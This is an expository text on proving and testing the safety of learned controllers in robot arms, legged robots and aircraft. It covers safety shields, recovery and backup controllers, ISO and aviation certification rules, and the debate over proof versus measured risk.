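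No program can always predict whether such a system will fail, because the system can simulate a computer. A continuous variable can store the whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the variable adds one to n, and the switching rules can carry out the computer's instructions. If the system fails exactly when the simulated computer stops, a program that could always predict failures could also predict whether any computer program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

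The theorem rules out a program that takes any machine and any controller and always returns the right answer. A practical verifier therefore needs a third answer, "unknown", or may run forever. The theorem doesn't show that any particular machine is impossible to verify. The car in front of the wall has a proof of a few lines, and the balancing machine has one with two cases. Engineers can also choose a controller with a proof in mind, as they do when they train it together with a certificate.

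Finding a failure is easier than proving that there is none. For the simple systems in the theorem, a program can examine longer and longer sequences of switches and will eventually find a failure if one is possible. Otherwise the search never ends, so proving safety for unlimited time requires another method, such as finding a forward invariant set.

The imitation also requires unlimited precision, because a variable that stores 1/2ⁿ must distinguish ever smaller values. Real machines have noise, and their computers store a limited number of digits. If 12 state variables have 32 bits each, there are about 10¹¹⁵ possible states. Because that number is finite, the question becomes decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check one by one.

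Bak and Tran prove that if they keep making the rounding finer, their method will either find a failure of the original system or prove the rounded system safe. This doesn't conflict with undecidability, because proving the rounded system safe doesn't settle whether the original system is safe. Part of their argument also relies on the limited precision of computer numbers.

### After the network learns again

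A proof holds only for the weights it was made for, so it does not cover a controller that has since been updated. Suppose the balancing controller continues to learn, and an update changes its response to a positive lean from 0.7 to 0.1. Each lean is then 1.1 times the last instead of 0.5 times, and a machine that starts at 5 degrees falls after eight steps.

The safest procedure is to keep running the old controller until a verifier has proved the new one safe, so that every controller that runs the machine has a proof. Dejavu does something similar, testing a new controller on recorded data before switching to it. But the fastest proof for the quadrotor took 33 seconds, and its controller makes 330 decisions in that time. That is fast enough for updates between flights, but not for a controller that changes at every step. If the verifier can't reach an answer, the machine has to keep the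 old controller, even if the new one is safe.

A proof can also cover a range of weights from the start. The balancing machine stays within 10 degrees as long as its response to a positive lean is between 0.2 and 2.2, so any update that keeps the response in this range is safe and needs no new proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of the verifier NNV can handle such changes in weights. However, each uncertain weight makes the bounds looser, and even an ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters.

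Alternatively, the designer can keep the certificate and limit how much the commands change. At a lean of 10 degrees, the original controller brings the machine back to 5, which leaves 5 degrees to spare. Any update that changes the command by at most 5 in every state therefore keeps the machine upright. To check this limit, the designer has to compare the original and updated networks over the whole region. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express questions about several networks at once.

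If a new proof is necessary, the verifier can reuse the case splits from the old one, as Ugare, Banerjee, Misailovic and Singh showed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). A slightly changed network often needs similar splits, so reusing them saves time, but the verifier still has to check every case for the new weights.

The proof also depends on the machine's dynamics, so it can stop applying even if the network stays the same. If a heavier load makes the balancing machine's uncorrected lean grow by 80 per cent per step instead of 20, the original controller turns a lean of x into 1.1x at the next step, and the machine falls as it did after the bad update.

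## Robots that can stop and robots that cannot

The balancing machine stays upright only while its controller keeps giving suitable commands, but a robot arm bolted to a workbench can just stop. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a safety filter, called a "shield", that lets a learner move an arm only while the arm can still come to a complete stop before a person could reach it.

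### A stop for every movement

The arm has six joints and stands on a bench where a person is working. Five times a second, the learner chooses new target angles for the joints, and a planner turns them into a path. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checks the next 4 milliseconds of this path.

At each check, the shield adds an emergency stop to the end of the planned movement. It then calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it has stopped and all the space the person could reach in that time. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, the arm carries out the emergency stop that passed the previous check. During an emergency stop, the arm stays on its planned path but brakes up to five times as hard as in normal operation.

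The proof uses the same induction as for the predictive filter, with standstill as the terminal set, and assumes that the arm starts at rest. The guarantee therefore holds even in the first episode, when the learner's weights are random.

Suppose the arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s and can brake steadily to a stop in 0.3 s, while the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Until the arm has stopped, they cover

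person: 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m

arm: ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

so the arm has to start braking while the gap is still more than 0.63 m. If the measured position of the person can be wrong by 5 cm and is 0.1 s old, the person may be 21 cm closer than measured, and the necessary gap grows to 0.84 m. A slower arm can work closer to people. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking and perfect sensing, 0.28 m is enough.

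### No contact while the arm moves

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with recorded movements of a real person who walked up to the bench and used a wrench. Each training run had 6,000 episodes. When the targets were random, the learner without a shield had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes, and the learner with the shield had none. Both eventually reached about 65 per cent of their targets.

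About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended because the person walked into the stopped arm. In another 25 per cent, the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target.

In a second test, the shortest path to the target led through the person. The unshielded learner collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them during the second half. Only the shielded learner learned to go around the person. Overrides had slowed the quadrotor's learning, but here the shield helped, because without it each collision ended the episode before the learner could find out what lay beyond the person.

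The shield guarantees only that the arm is at rest whenever a person touches it, so the collisions with the stopped arm don't contradict the proof. The failure set also leaves out a heavy part slipping from the gripper.

The guarantee holds in the worst case, provided that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, the sensors locate every joint of the body within a known error, and the arm follows its planned path exactly. Raising the assumed speed from 1.6 to 2 m/s increases the gap in the example from 0.63 to 0.75 m. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 1.2 m during the stop and could hit the arm while it was still moving.

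*X-Safe* (2026) offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee against collisions for surroundings that hardly change, which rules out a person walking around the bench. The method transfers between different robot arms, and the guarantee held in simulation and on hardware, even when commands were chosen to make it fail.

### What geometry settles in advance

An arm has another advantage over a car on an unknown road. Its kinematics, the relationship between its joint angles and the positions of its parts, depend only on lengths and angles that the manufacturer knows. The learner doesn't have to discover the kinematics, so a filter can use them to enforce limits from the start.

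As an invented example, take an arm with two links, 0.5 m and 0.4 m long, whose tip must stay above a table at shoulder height. The first link points 60 degrees upwards and the second 30 degrees downwards, which puts the tip 0.233 m above the table. Its height changes at

0.596 · q̇₁ + 0.346 · q̇₂

in m/s, where q̇₁ and q̇₂ are the speeds of the shoulder and elbow in radians per second. If the learner proposes −0.5 and 0, the tip sinks at 0.298 m/s. A barrier function equal to the height, with γ = 1 per second, permits only 0.233 m/s. The closest permitted speeds are −0.418 and 0.047, so the filter slows the shoulder and raises the forearm slightly.

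Both coefficients come from the arm's geometry, whereas a valid barrier function for the car had to contain the braking limit, which depends on the road. Mass, friction and payload still matter for the arm because they determine how closely the joints follow the commanded speeds. The filter therefore needs a limit on the tracking error and a margin to cover it, but it doesn't need a model of everything the learner might do.

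### Gentle contact

An arm that always stops before contact can't hand anyone a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for people and robots, therefore includes a mode in which the arm slows to 5 mm/s before it touches anyone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows faster contact if the arm's kinetic energy stays below an injury limit for the body part it might hit.

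The limit on the arm's kinetic energy depends on whether the arm could trap a body part against something. For a hand and a tool with a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it can't. In one test, the moving mass at the contact point was 4.26 kg, so ½mv² gives a top speed of 0.42 m/s for a free hand and 0.10 m/s for a trapped one.

The new shield rules out trapping if the person can't reach the surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. Kinematics give the speed of each point only at separate moments, so the shield adds a margin based on the largest possible jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For a control cycle of 6 ms and a jerk of 100 m/s³, the margin is less than half a millimetre per second.

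They tested this on a real Schunk arm that repeated a scripted pick-and-place movement, without a learner, while a person worked beside it. The arm made 93.7 per cent of the progress it would have made without a shield, compared with 55.9 per cent for a shield that stops the arm before contact. They also measured the arm's force on a sensor that stood in for a trapped body part. They did this five times for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

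However, the proof assumes that the person doesn't make the impact worse by moving into the arm, an assumption the stopping shield doesn't need. The proof also covers only the first impact. To limit the force on a hand that stays trapped, the researchers used a separate sensor that made the arm react within a tenth of a second.

### The 2025 standard for industrial robots

Engineers who install robot arms near people can follow ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers complete installations and now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

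The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can count as collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a box of tissues may be dangerous with a hot metal bolt. The installer has to assess the risk of contact between people and moving parts, and the standard sets requirements for three methods of working together:

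- Hand-guided control, where a person leads the arm.
- Speed and separation monitoring, where the arm keeps a minimum distance that depends on how fast it and the person can move. The first shield works this way.
- Power and force limiting, where contact is allowed but has to stay below limits for each part of the body. The second shield works this way.

The standard's minimum distance calculation is binding, but its annex of contact limits is only informative. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on the distance method from the earlier specification, with external sensors observing the workspace. According to A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, that specification allowed people to touch a moving robot only if the robot used power and force limiting.

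The standard also sets requirements for fault detection, speed monitoring and supervised standstill. IBF Solutions, a company that sells safety software, notes that Part 1 now has a separate class for very weak robots, with reduced requirements for their control systems. No clause heading in Part 2 mentions controllers that learn. An engineer would presumably assess the shield as a safety function and treat the learner behind it as an ordinary task program.

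A robot can meet the standard without being proved safe. Thumm and colleagues criticise a mode in the standard's final draft that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a moving mass of 4.26 kg has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times their limit for a hand trapped against a sharp edge.

Part 2 applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of robots on mobile platforms. A walking robot therefore needs other rules. It also needs a different kind of backup, because it may fall if it stops.

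### A quadruped with a recovery controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google researchers trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot on real ground, whereas the quadruped that learned with the conservative safety critic existed only in simulation. The robot could already walk, because a conventional controller calculated the forces in its legs. The learner adjusted settings such as stepping frequency and foot positions.

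A recovery controller stood by to catch the robot. It took over whenever the robot entered a "trigger set", which meant that at least one of these conditions was true:

- The body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It was tilted by more than 15 degrees.
- It was moving sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It was rolling faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The full rule also keeps the recovery controller active until a simple model predicts that the learner could run for the next w steps without entering the trigger set. This prevents rapid switching between the two. In simulation, looking further ahead also reduced falls. On one task, the robot fell 551 times with no look-ahead and 204 times with a look-ahead of 20 steps (0.32 seconds), but the recovery controller was active almost twice as often with the look-ahead.

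The real robot's computer was too slow to make these predictions, so the researchers set w to zero and let the recovery controller run for one second each time. They used a conventional recovery controller tuned in simulation because it worked better on the real robot than a learned one.

| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 min | 0 | 34 per cent less energy than the standard trot |
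| "Catwalk" with the feet close together | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41 per cent closer than normal |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four hops in a row |

The times add up to 102 minutes, although the abstract gives 115. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports exactly four falls in the balancing task, or one every seven minutes. The learner for that task had first trained in simulation.

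In the energy task, the recovery controller's share of the steps dropped from 20 per cent to almost zero, so the learner had found a gait that rarely required intervention. In the balancing task, it dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent. A competing method that used a learned critic to decide when to intervene also avoided falls at the start of the catwalk task, but its recovery controller was active for 75.6 per cent of the steps, compared with 6.8 per cent with this method.

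The robot went 45 minutes without a fall while learning to walk differently, which is impressive. If falls occur at a constant rate, however, that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to four falls an hour. The simulations were much longer and included many falls. In 13,600 attempts, the robot fell in 2.5 per cent on the catwalk and 7.2 per cent on two legs.

Nobody had proved that the recovery controller could save the robot from every state at the edge of the trigger set, although the switching rule resembles the one that kept the quadrotor off the floor. The researchers based the set on a theory of balance, then adjusted it by running random commands on the real robot. Their theorem assumes linear dynamics and bounds how much an inaccurate model can worsen the robot's tracking of a target path, but it does not bound the number of falls. Yang acknowledges that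 the analysis omits nonlinear dynamics and uncertainty about the surroundings.

### Why a walking robot can't just stop

The simplest model of balance treats the robot as a weight at a constant height z above the ground, supported by a leg without mass. If the weight is at horizontal position x and the foot is at p, then

ẍ = (g/z) · (x − p)

where g is gravity. The further the body is from a point above the foot, the faster it accelerates away from it. To come to rest over a new foothold, the robot has to put its foot at the capture point

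ξ = x + ẋ/ω, with ω = √(g/z)

For the A1 at a height of 25 cm, a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s shifts this point by 8 cm. Yang and colleagues designed the trigger set to keep the shift within 10 cm.

But the foot takes time to get there, and meanwhile the distance from the old foothold to the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωt). Suppose a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 m high and directly above its foot, moving forwards at 1 m/s. The capture point is 30 cm ahead of that foot. If the next step takes 0.3 s, the capture point will be 82 cm ahead of the old foothold when the other foot lands. A robot with a maximum step of 60 cm can't reach it, so it can't stop in one step. It could do so only if it were moving slower than 0.74 m/s at the start of the step.

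This limit on speed is similar to the car's, except that the robot stops by placing a step correctly instead of braking. It can't take that step without power. Even when standing still, a two-legged robot would fall without power, because it needs constant small corrections to stay upright.

### Contacts, ground and simplified models

The model above describes the robot between steps. When a foot lands, the force on it jumps from zero to a large part of the robot's weight within milliseconds, and the speeds of the joints can jump too. A four-legged robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, each with its own dynamics, which makes it a hybrid system. Over ten moments in a row, there are about 10¹² possible sequences of these combinations. No program can decide safety for every hybrid system.

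The jumps are also a problem for learning methods, because most guarantees for exploration assume that similar states behave similarly. A robot with its foot 1 mm above the floor is in almost the same state as one with its foot on the floor, but its dynamics are very different.

The robot also has to rely on ground it hasn't touched yet. In the simple model, the horizontal force on the foot divided by the vertical force equals the foot's horizontal distance from the body divided by the body's height. A foot 30 cm ahead of a body 90 cm high therefore needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.33. If the coefficient is only 0.2, the foot slips whenever it is more than 18 cm ahead. The delivery robot could take the long route to avoid its untested floor panel, but a robot walking on new ground has to trust an untested spot with every step.

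Proofs for such machines usually concern a simplified model. The A1 has 12 joints, so a full description takes 36 numbers: the position and orientation of the body, the joint angles, and the rates of change of all of these. The model that the Google researchers used for predictions needs only 12 numbers, because it treats the robot as one rigid body with forces acting on it at the feet.

To extend a guarantee from the model to the real robot, the designer needs a bound on the model's error, and contact makes this bound hard to keep small. If a foot misses a step, the model still includes a supporting force that the real robot no longer has. A bound large enough to cover this error may leave the filter with no permitted command.

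SPiDR (2025), LEAP-CBF (2026) and the method of Mestres and colleagues (2026) have all run on real legged robots, but none of their theorems proves that a physical robot won't fall.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) applies a predictive safety filter to learned walking controllers. Balance is hard to guarantee this way because of the terminal set. For the arm, this set is standstill, but a walking robot needs a set in which it can keep its balance against every push and on every surface the designer allows for.

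### A standard for robots that balance

The standards for industrial machines had also left these robots out. The proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have two legs, four legs or wheels. The draft excludes robots in homes or places open to the public, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely.

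In June 2025 the text was a working draft. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and ISO had started the consultation on it (stage 30.20). It still needed a wider vote and final approval before publication. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow.

Keeping people at a distance can protect them even without a proof that a robot won't fall. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 m tall, takes one second to fall and doesn't slide. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s has to be at least 3.3 m away when the fall begins to avoid being hit, about five times the distance for the arm.

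## Aircraft with a backup controller, and how much safety is demanded

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so like a walking robot it needs a backup controller that keeps it moving safely. The X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, has had one for decades. In 2023, learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet (610 m) at 1,200 miles per hour.

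### What protected the X-62A

The main protection was much older than the learned controllers. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* explains that the original flight control computer also still runs alongside the test system.

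The safety pilots could disengage the learned controller, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This does not count automatic trips. But a person is a weak last defence at such speeds. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The team also started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes only later.

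Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the controllers were "completely unproven robots" but that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Both can be true if the safety trips work whatever the controller does. The 21 flights without a crash are weak evidence of safety, because at 95 per cent confidence they are consistent with a crash risk of up to 13 per cent per flight.

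The arrangement also let the team change the controllers quickly. Kohler counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights. The team would have had to redo a proof about the controller itself after each change.

### An unproved controller and a trusted one

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, who developed it with colleagues in the 1990s, describes it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller flies the machine as long as the state stays within the region from which a simple, well-understood controller can recover. Simplex switches the whole controller, whereas most safety filters correct single commands. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

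Aviation's version is called run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which the developer shows before use that the function itself is correct. ASTM intends the architecture for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, but the title of the 2021 edition covers aircraft in general. Regulators took an interest early on. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, is a co-author of the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind a revision of the standard.

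Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to learned components. A learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should keep that behavior from affecting safety. Ideally, Collins Aerospace would like engineers to verify the architecture with formal methods.

### What has to be proved instead

With this design, the safety proof no longer has to cover the learned controller. It has to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switch works, and that the backup succeeds from every state where it may have to take over.

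As an invented example, suppose a learned controller has put a jet into a 45-degree dive at a constant 200 m/s. The backup needs one second to level the wings, during which the jet loses 141 m. It then pulls up at 4 g (39 m/s²) across the flight path, which gives a turning circle with a radius of 200²/39 ≈ 1,020 m. The pull-up costs

1,020 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 299 m

so the monitor has to act while the jet is at least 440 m above the ground. A delay of 0.2 seconds in the measurements adds 28 m. In a 60-degree dive the minimum height is about 683 m, so a single fixed altitude limit would either be too low for steep dives or needlessly restrict shallow ones.

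If ice or damage limits the pull-up to 2 g, the jet needs 739 m instead of 440 m. A monitor that assumes 4 g will then hand control to the backup as designed, but too late to keep the jet from hitting the ground. The jet's safe set depends on what the backup can do, just as the car's depended on its brakes.

Since 2014, operational F-16s have carried a system that makes this kind of calculation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low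 flying, so Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment, which leaves little margin for an error in the map or the predicted path.

The switch has to work even when the learned controller malfunctions, for example by taking up all the computer's processing time, so it needs its own hardware or a guaranteed share of the computer. It must also not hand control to the backup unnecessarily. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. MCAS wasn't a backup controller, but a monitor with a bad sensor could cause the same type of accident, so the proof must also cover the risk of false alarms.

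The last requirement is usually the hardest, and nobody had proved it for the quadruped's recovery controller. An aircraft has an easier starting point, because steady level flight can serve as its safe state for a while. But fuel eventually runs out, so a backup that keeps the aircraft safe indefinitely must also be able to land. The X-62A leaves this to its safety pilot, who is trained and trusted but can't be verified. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup for the entire flight.

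### Where one in a billion comes from

Civil aviation rules allow a small probability of a crash. EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) and the FAA require each failure condition that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause such a condition.

EASA's guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains where the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

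Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. At the permitted rate, a particular catastrophic condition has a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time. If all hundred conditions occurred at the permitted rate, the type would have nine such accidents on average.

Regulators assign each software item a development assurance level from A to E, depending on how serious its failure would be, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. Level A requires the most thorough specification, review and testing. These requirements control how developers work, on the assumption that careful work leaves few dangerous errors.

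### Why testing can't reach the number

If a controller fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of flying t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05 at that rate, which gives

t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

without a single failure. That is about 340,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take a thousand years, and even its 90 million hours over 30 years could only rule out rates above 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 33 times the limit. An update to the controller also weakens the case for counting the hours flown before it.

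Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing is impractical, and that redundancy doesn't remove the problem. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would fail together once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

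Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by treating probabilities as degrees of belief. After a controller has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, someone with no strong prior opinion can be only about 50 per cent confident that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one. The same odds apply to any other length of time, provided the future period is as long as the past one.

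In simulation, a thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would finish three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result would be a failure rate for the simulator, not for the aircraft. Random simulation can also miss dangerous cases that the simulator is able to reproduce, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks.

A monitored design needs much less testing. If the learned controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, the monitor, switch and backup may fail in at most one rescue in a million. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence takes three million successful rescues rather than three billion hours of testing. But the test rescues must resemble the real ones. Ice that disrupts the learned controller may also weaken the backup. If it does, a backup tested only in good conditions will fail more often than the tests suggest.

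### Rules for learned components in 2026

No regulator has yet worked out how to give a learned flight controller a level A approval. The main obstacle, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, is that certification requires developers to trace every function of the software to a documented requirement and test it, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training data. The FAA and EASA are still developing guidance for such systems.

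EASA has published the most detail. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024 covers models that are "frozen" at approval and explicitly excludes learning during operation and reinforcement learning. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, EASA will at first refuse applications with learned items at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, it will accept only level D.

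According to the paper, designers also should not reduce the assurance level of any item within a learned component and its supporting parts. This limits the benefit of run-time assurance, which is attractive because the complex function needs less assurance of its own. Designers might still get some credit for a separate monitor outside that group.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or be absent. An engineer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before it flies, so the proposal doesn't necessarily allow controllers to learn in flight.

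Concept papers aren't binding. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

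The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates the problem of "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from that of "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It favours introducing AI step by step, but it doesn't approve any system.

The industry is writing its own standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, through SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes its "W-shaped" process, in which developers design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. Regulators are expected to accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with their own rules. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*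 (2025) gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is not due until June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

EASA's proposals are unfinished and the FAA is still at the planning stage, so neither has a settled way to approve an airliner controller that changes its own weights in flight. The X-62A could fly under different conditions, as a military test aircraft with a safety pilot on board.

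### Should the aim be a proof or a number?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic should aim to prove that the systems are safe. Tests leave some situations untested, and a capable system may encounter many of them. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the diving jet, the world model would contain the equations of flight, the terrain and limits on the wind, and the specification would forbid hitting the ground.

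The oldest objection is that nobody can prove the world model is correct. Brian Cantwell Smith made this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), using the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland. In 1960, the station reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the program met its specification wouldn't have helped, because the designers hadn't considered the moon.

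Critics also worry that the word "proved" encourages more trust than the proof deserves. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microprocessor that British government researchers designed for safety-critical uses. A company that had licensed VIPER sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over the claim that the chip's design had been proved correct, but the company went out of business before a court could decide what "proof" meant.

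Andrew Dickson applied the objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. He also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems such as living organisms, which nobody has modeled accurately enough and whose starting conditions nobody can measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model. They argue that the model can be inexact as long as it is broad enough to include what really happens, and that experts can inspect and criticise an explicit model. They also allow the verifier to establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. This is a good answer for an aircraft, because engineers know its physics well. It is weaker for settings that involve people or biology, where a model broad enough to cover everything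 may not permit any useful action. The racing car's filter had the same problem when the assumed model error was too large.

Regulators generally aim for a tolerable risk rather than zero risk. The British Health and Safety Executive explains the reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). People accept some risk in return for a benefit, provided that someone controls the risk and reduces it further where reasonably practicable. As a guide, the upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and a chance of 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. On this view, requiring zero risk would mean giving up air travel, and people who drove instead would face a higher risk.

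The difficulty is that nobody can measure a risk of 10⁻⁹, as Butler and Finelli showed. Supporters of proof can reasonably reply that a number this small always rests on a model, whether or not anyone has written it down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) offer a way to combine the two approaches in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They consider a complex system alongside one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. For an aircraft with a backup, their argument gives, apart from false alarms,

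rate of catastrophic failure ≤ rate at which the learned controller needs rescuing × probability that the backup system is imperfect

The formula makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup system always fails when the learned controller does. A perfect backup never fails, even in the ice that made the learned controller fail, so engineers don't have to show that the two fail independently. A proof raises the probability that the backup is perfect, and doubts about the proof's world model count toward the probability that the backup is imperfect.

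If the backup must take over from the learned controller once in 1,000 hours, meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires the backup to fail at most once in every million takeovers. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that the proof's assumptions about wind, ice and sensors are right can claim a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit.
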